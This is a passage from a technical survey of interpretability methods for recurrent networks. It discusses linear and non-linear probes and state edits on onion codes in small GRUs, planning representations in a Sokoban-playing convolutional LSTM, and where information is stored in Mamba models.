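| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 31 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Non-linear probe | 2 | 4 | 55 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
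| Onion probe | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Edit by single-symbol subspaces | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Edit by symbol-pair subspaces | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion edit | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The 64-unit network could repeat 97% of the sequences, but someone who relied on the linear probe would have concluded that it stored almost nothing. Using the ordinary non-linear probe instead would hardly have helped, since it reached only 4%.

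But the linear probe's score of 1% probably understates how much it could read. Guessing a single symbol at random would succeed 3% of the time, so these scores must be for whole sequences. The test set excluded sequences from the training set, which contained nearly all possible sequences of up to three symbols, so the test sequences were mostly four to nine symbols long. On sequences of those lengths, a probe that got 43% of individual symbols right, with independent errors, would score only about 1%. In an onion code, the first symbol should be much easier to read than the rest, but the published scores don't separate the results by position.

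Lee and colleagues list the onion code as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis. It doesn't contradict the weak version, which covers only some features and is supported by the larger GRUs. Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks lack room for a separate direction for each symbol at each position. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the linear probe scored 89% on 64-unit networks that they trained without feeding the outputs back in. The onion code also depends on this feedback, which lets the network peel off one symbol at a time.

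Whether the code is non-linear also depends on the sense of "linear". The onion edit adds a vector that depends only on the position and the two symbols. This arguably makes the code linear in Park and colleagues' intervention sense, even though it is not linear in the measurement sense. A successful edit also does not identify the code uniquely, since the onion edit worked on the largest networks too, where editing separate subspaces worked at least as well.

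In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) looked for the same code in a 128-unit LSTM that had learned to repeat English words. Each new speech sound changed the state less than the one before, as the onion account predicts, but the direction of the change for a given sound also varied with its position. The researchers therefore tried "spiral" edits, which rotate in direction and shrink in size from one position to the next. These worked better than both the onion and subspace edits, although they had fewer adjustable parameters than the onion edits. Edits failed more often when the resulting word would have broken the sound patterns of English, an effect that could not have appeared with random symbols.

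### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to test whether a recurrent network plans ahead when it plays Sokoban. In this game, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network had learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game.

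The network has three convolutional LSTM layers, which keep a separate 32-number cell state for each square of the grid and update it from the neighbouring squares. It goes through three rounds of updates before each move. The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers for both were the four directions and "never". These labels describe the network's own future behaviour, so the researchers could assign them only after the game ended. Each probe had only 160 weights and used the same weights on every square.

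Most squares have the label "never", so plain accuracy is uninformative. Bush and colleagues instead used F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds. Averaged over the four directions, the probe on the second layer scored 0.82 for the player's moves and 0.92 for box pushes. Baseline probes given the same square of the board instead of the cell state scored 0.06 and 0.08.

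That baseline is very weak because one square of the board contains almost no information about the route, while the cell state for that square can include information from anywhere on the board. When both kinds of probe were given a 3 × 3 patch, the baseline rose to 0.35 and 0.41, still far below the 0.86 and 0.93 for the second layer. An untrained network would be a stricter comparison, since its random weights would also mix in information from other squares. Probes on earlier versions of the network come closer to that comparison, and their scores rose substantially early in training.

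The predictions also improved when the network had more time. When the researchers forced it to stand still for the first five steps of a game, the probes' F1 rose over the 15 extra rounds of updates. In levels designed so that a hasty first push was a mistake, the network needed more of these steps when the relevant box was further away.

To test whether the network uses the plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the cell states along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the cell states at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random vectors of similar length.

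| Layer | Player's moves: F1 | Edits that worked | Random edits that worked | Box pushes: F1 | Edits that worked | Random edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 0.84 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 0.92 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 0.84 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

For box pushes, the probes did equally well on the first and third layers, but edits worked much more often on the third. As with BERT, the probe's score was a poor guide to where an intervention would have the most effect.

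Random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between random vectors. Part of the reason may be the small number of units. In 32 dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of about $1/\sqrt{32}$, or 0.18, along any given direction, compared with 0.04 in the 650-unit layers of the agreement studies. Another possible reason is that almost any disturbance along the short route makes the network avoid it.

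Giulianelli and colleagues had likewise moved an LSTM's state along a probe's weight vector in 2018, but only towards the correct grammatical number and without reporting a random control. The Sokoban experiment has that control and pushes the network towards a worse choice, which makes it stronger evidence that the network uses the decoded information. However, the 2018 study edited the state only once, at the subject, and the effect lasted until the verb. In Sokoban, the researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step, so the results are weaker evidence about whether the network would keep to an altered plan on its own.

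The levels that Bush and colleagues built to test their edits were also simple. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) applies linear probes to a similar network and tests them on hard levels. In a later revision, it objects that most toy levels don't require long-term planning. This objection doesn't apply to Bush and colleagues' F1 scores, which come from ordinary Sokoban levels.

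### Two places to look in Mamba

Mamba, a family of language models introduced in 2023, brought recurrence back to large language models. Each layer has its own recurrent state, which it updates by

$$h_t = A_t\, h_{t-1} + B_t\, x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the current token's vector, which the model passes from layer to layer as a transformer does. A gate controls how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new token to write. An LSTM's gates depend on both $x_t$ and the previous hidden state, but Mamba's depend only on $x_t$. A Mamba layer can therefore give more weight to an important token only if the token's vector already indicates its importance.

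Researchers can look for information in either the token vectors or the recurrent states, much as they can choose between $h$ and $c$ in an LSTM. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, compared the two using Jacobian lenses instead of trained probes. They tested whether the lenses could recover intermediate concepts that a model needs to reach an answer. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, based on how highly the lens ranked the right word. In a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, the recurrent states scored higher on all six types of task. On order-of-operations arithmetic problems, they scored 0.795, compared with 0.460 for the token vectors. Researchers who examined only the token vectors, as is usual with transformers, would have missed much of the information the model stored.

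Reading a concept from the model was again easier than using it to control the model. If a prompt leads the model to represent Brazil internally and then output the language spoken there, replacing Brazil with Mexico in that internal representation should change the answer to Spanish. In such tasks, the edits often made the model output the new concept instead of the answer that follows from it.

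Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, used linear probes to find out why Mamba models are bad at looking things up. They gave two Mamba-2 models (7.3 and 8 billion parameters) a name followed by a long phonebook and asked for that person's number. Since the name came first, the models needed to remember only one entry, yet they often failed. Putting the word "target" before the correct entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

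The probes used the vector of an entry's last digit to predict whether the entry was the one the model needed. With the marker, they could do this within one or two layers. Without it, they reached their best performance only after nearly ten layers. Probes on the gates lagged by several layers in both cases.

This lag bears on the argument that linearly decodable information is ready for the network to use. Mamba computes its gates from the token's vector with essentially a single linear layer. The gates could therefore respond to an entry's relevance as soon as a linear probe can decode it, but for several layers they mostly don't. The gate vector is harder to probe than the token's vector because it has only one number per head, but probes succeed on later gates, which have the same format.

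Yarden and colleagues also changed the gates directly. They copied the gate values for the ten digits of the right number from a run with the marker into a run without it, and accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked version. Copying in the other direction removed the benefit of the marker. Most of the gain came from the early and middle layers, including some where a probe could already detect that the entry was relevant but the gates did not yet reflect it.
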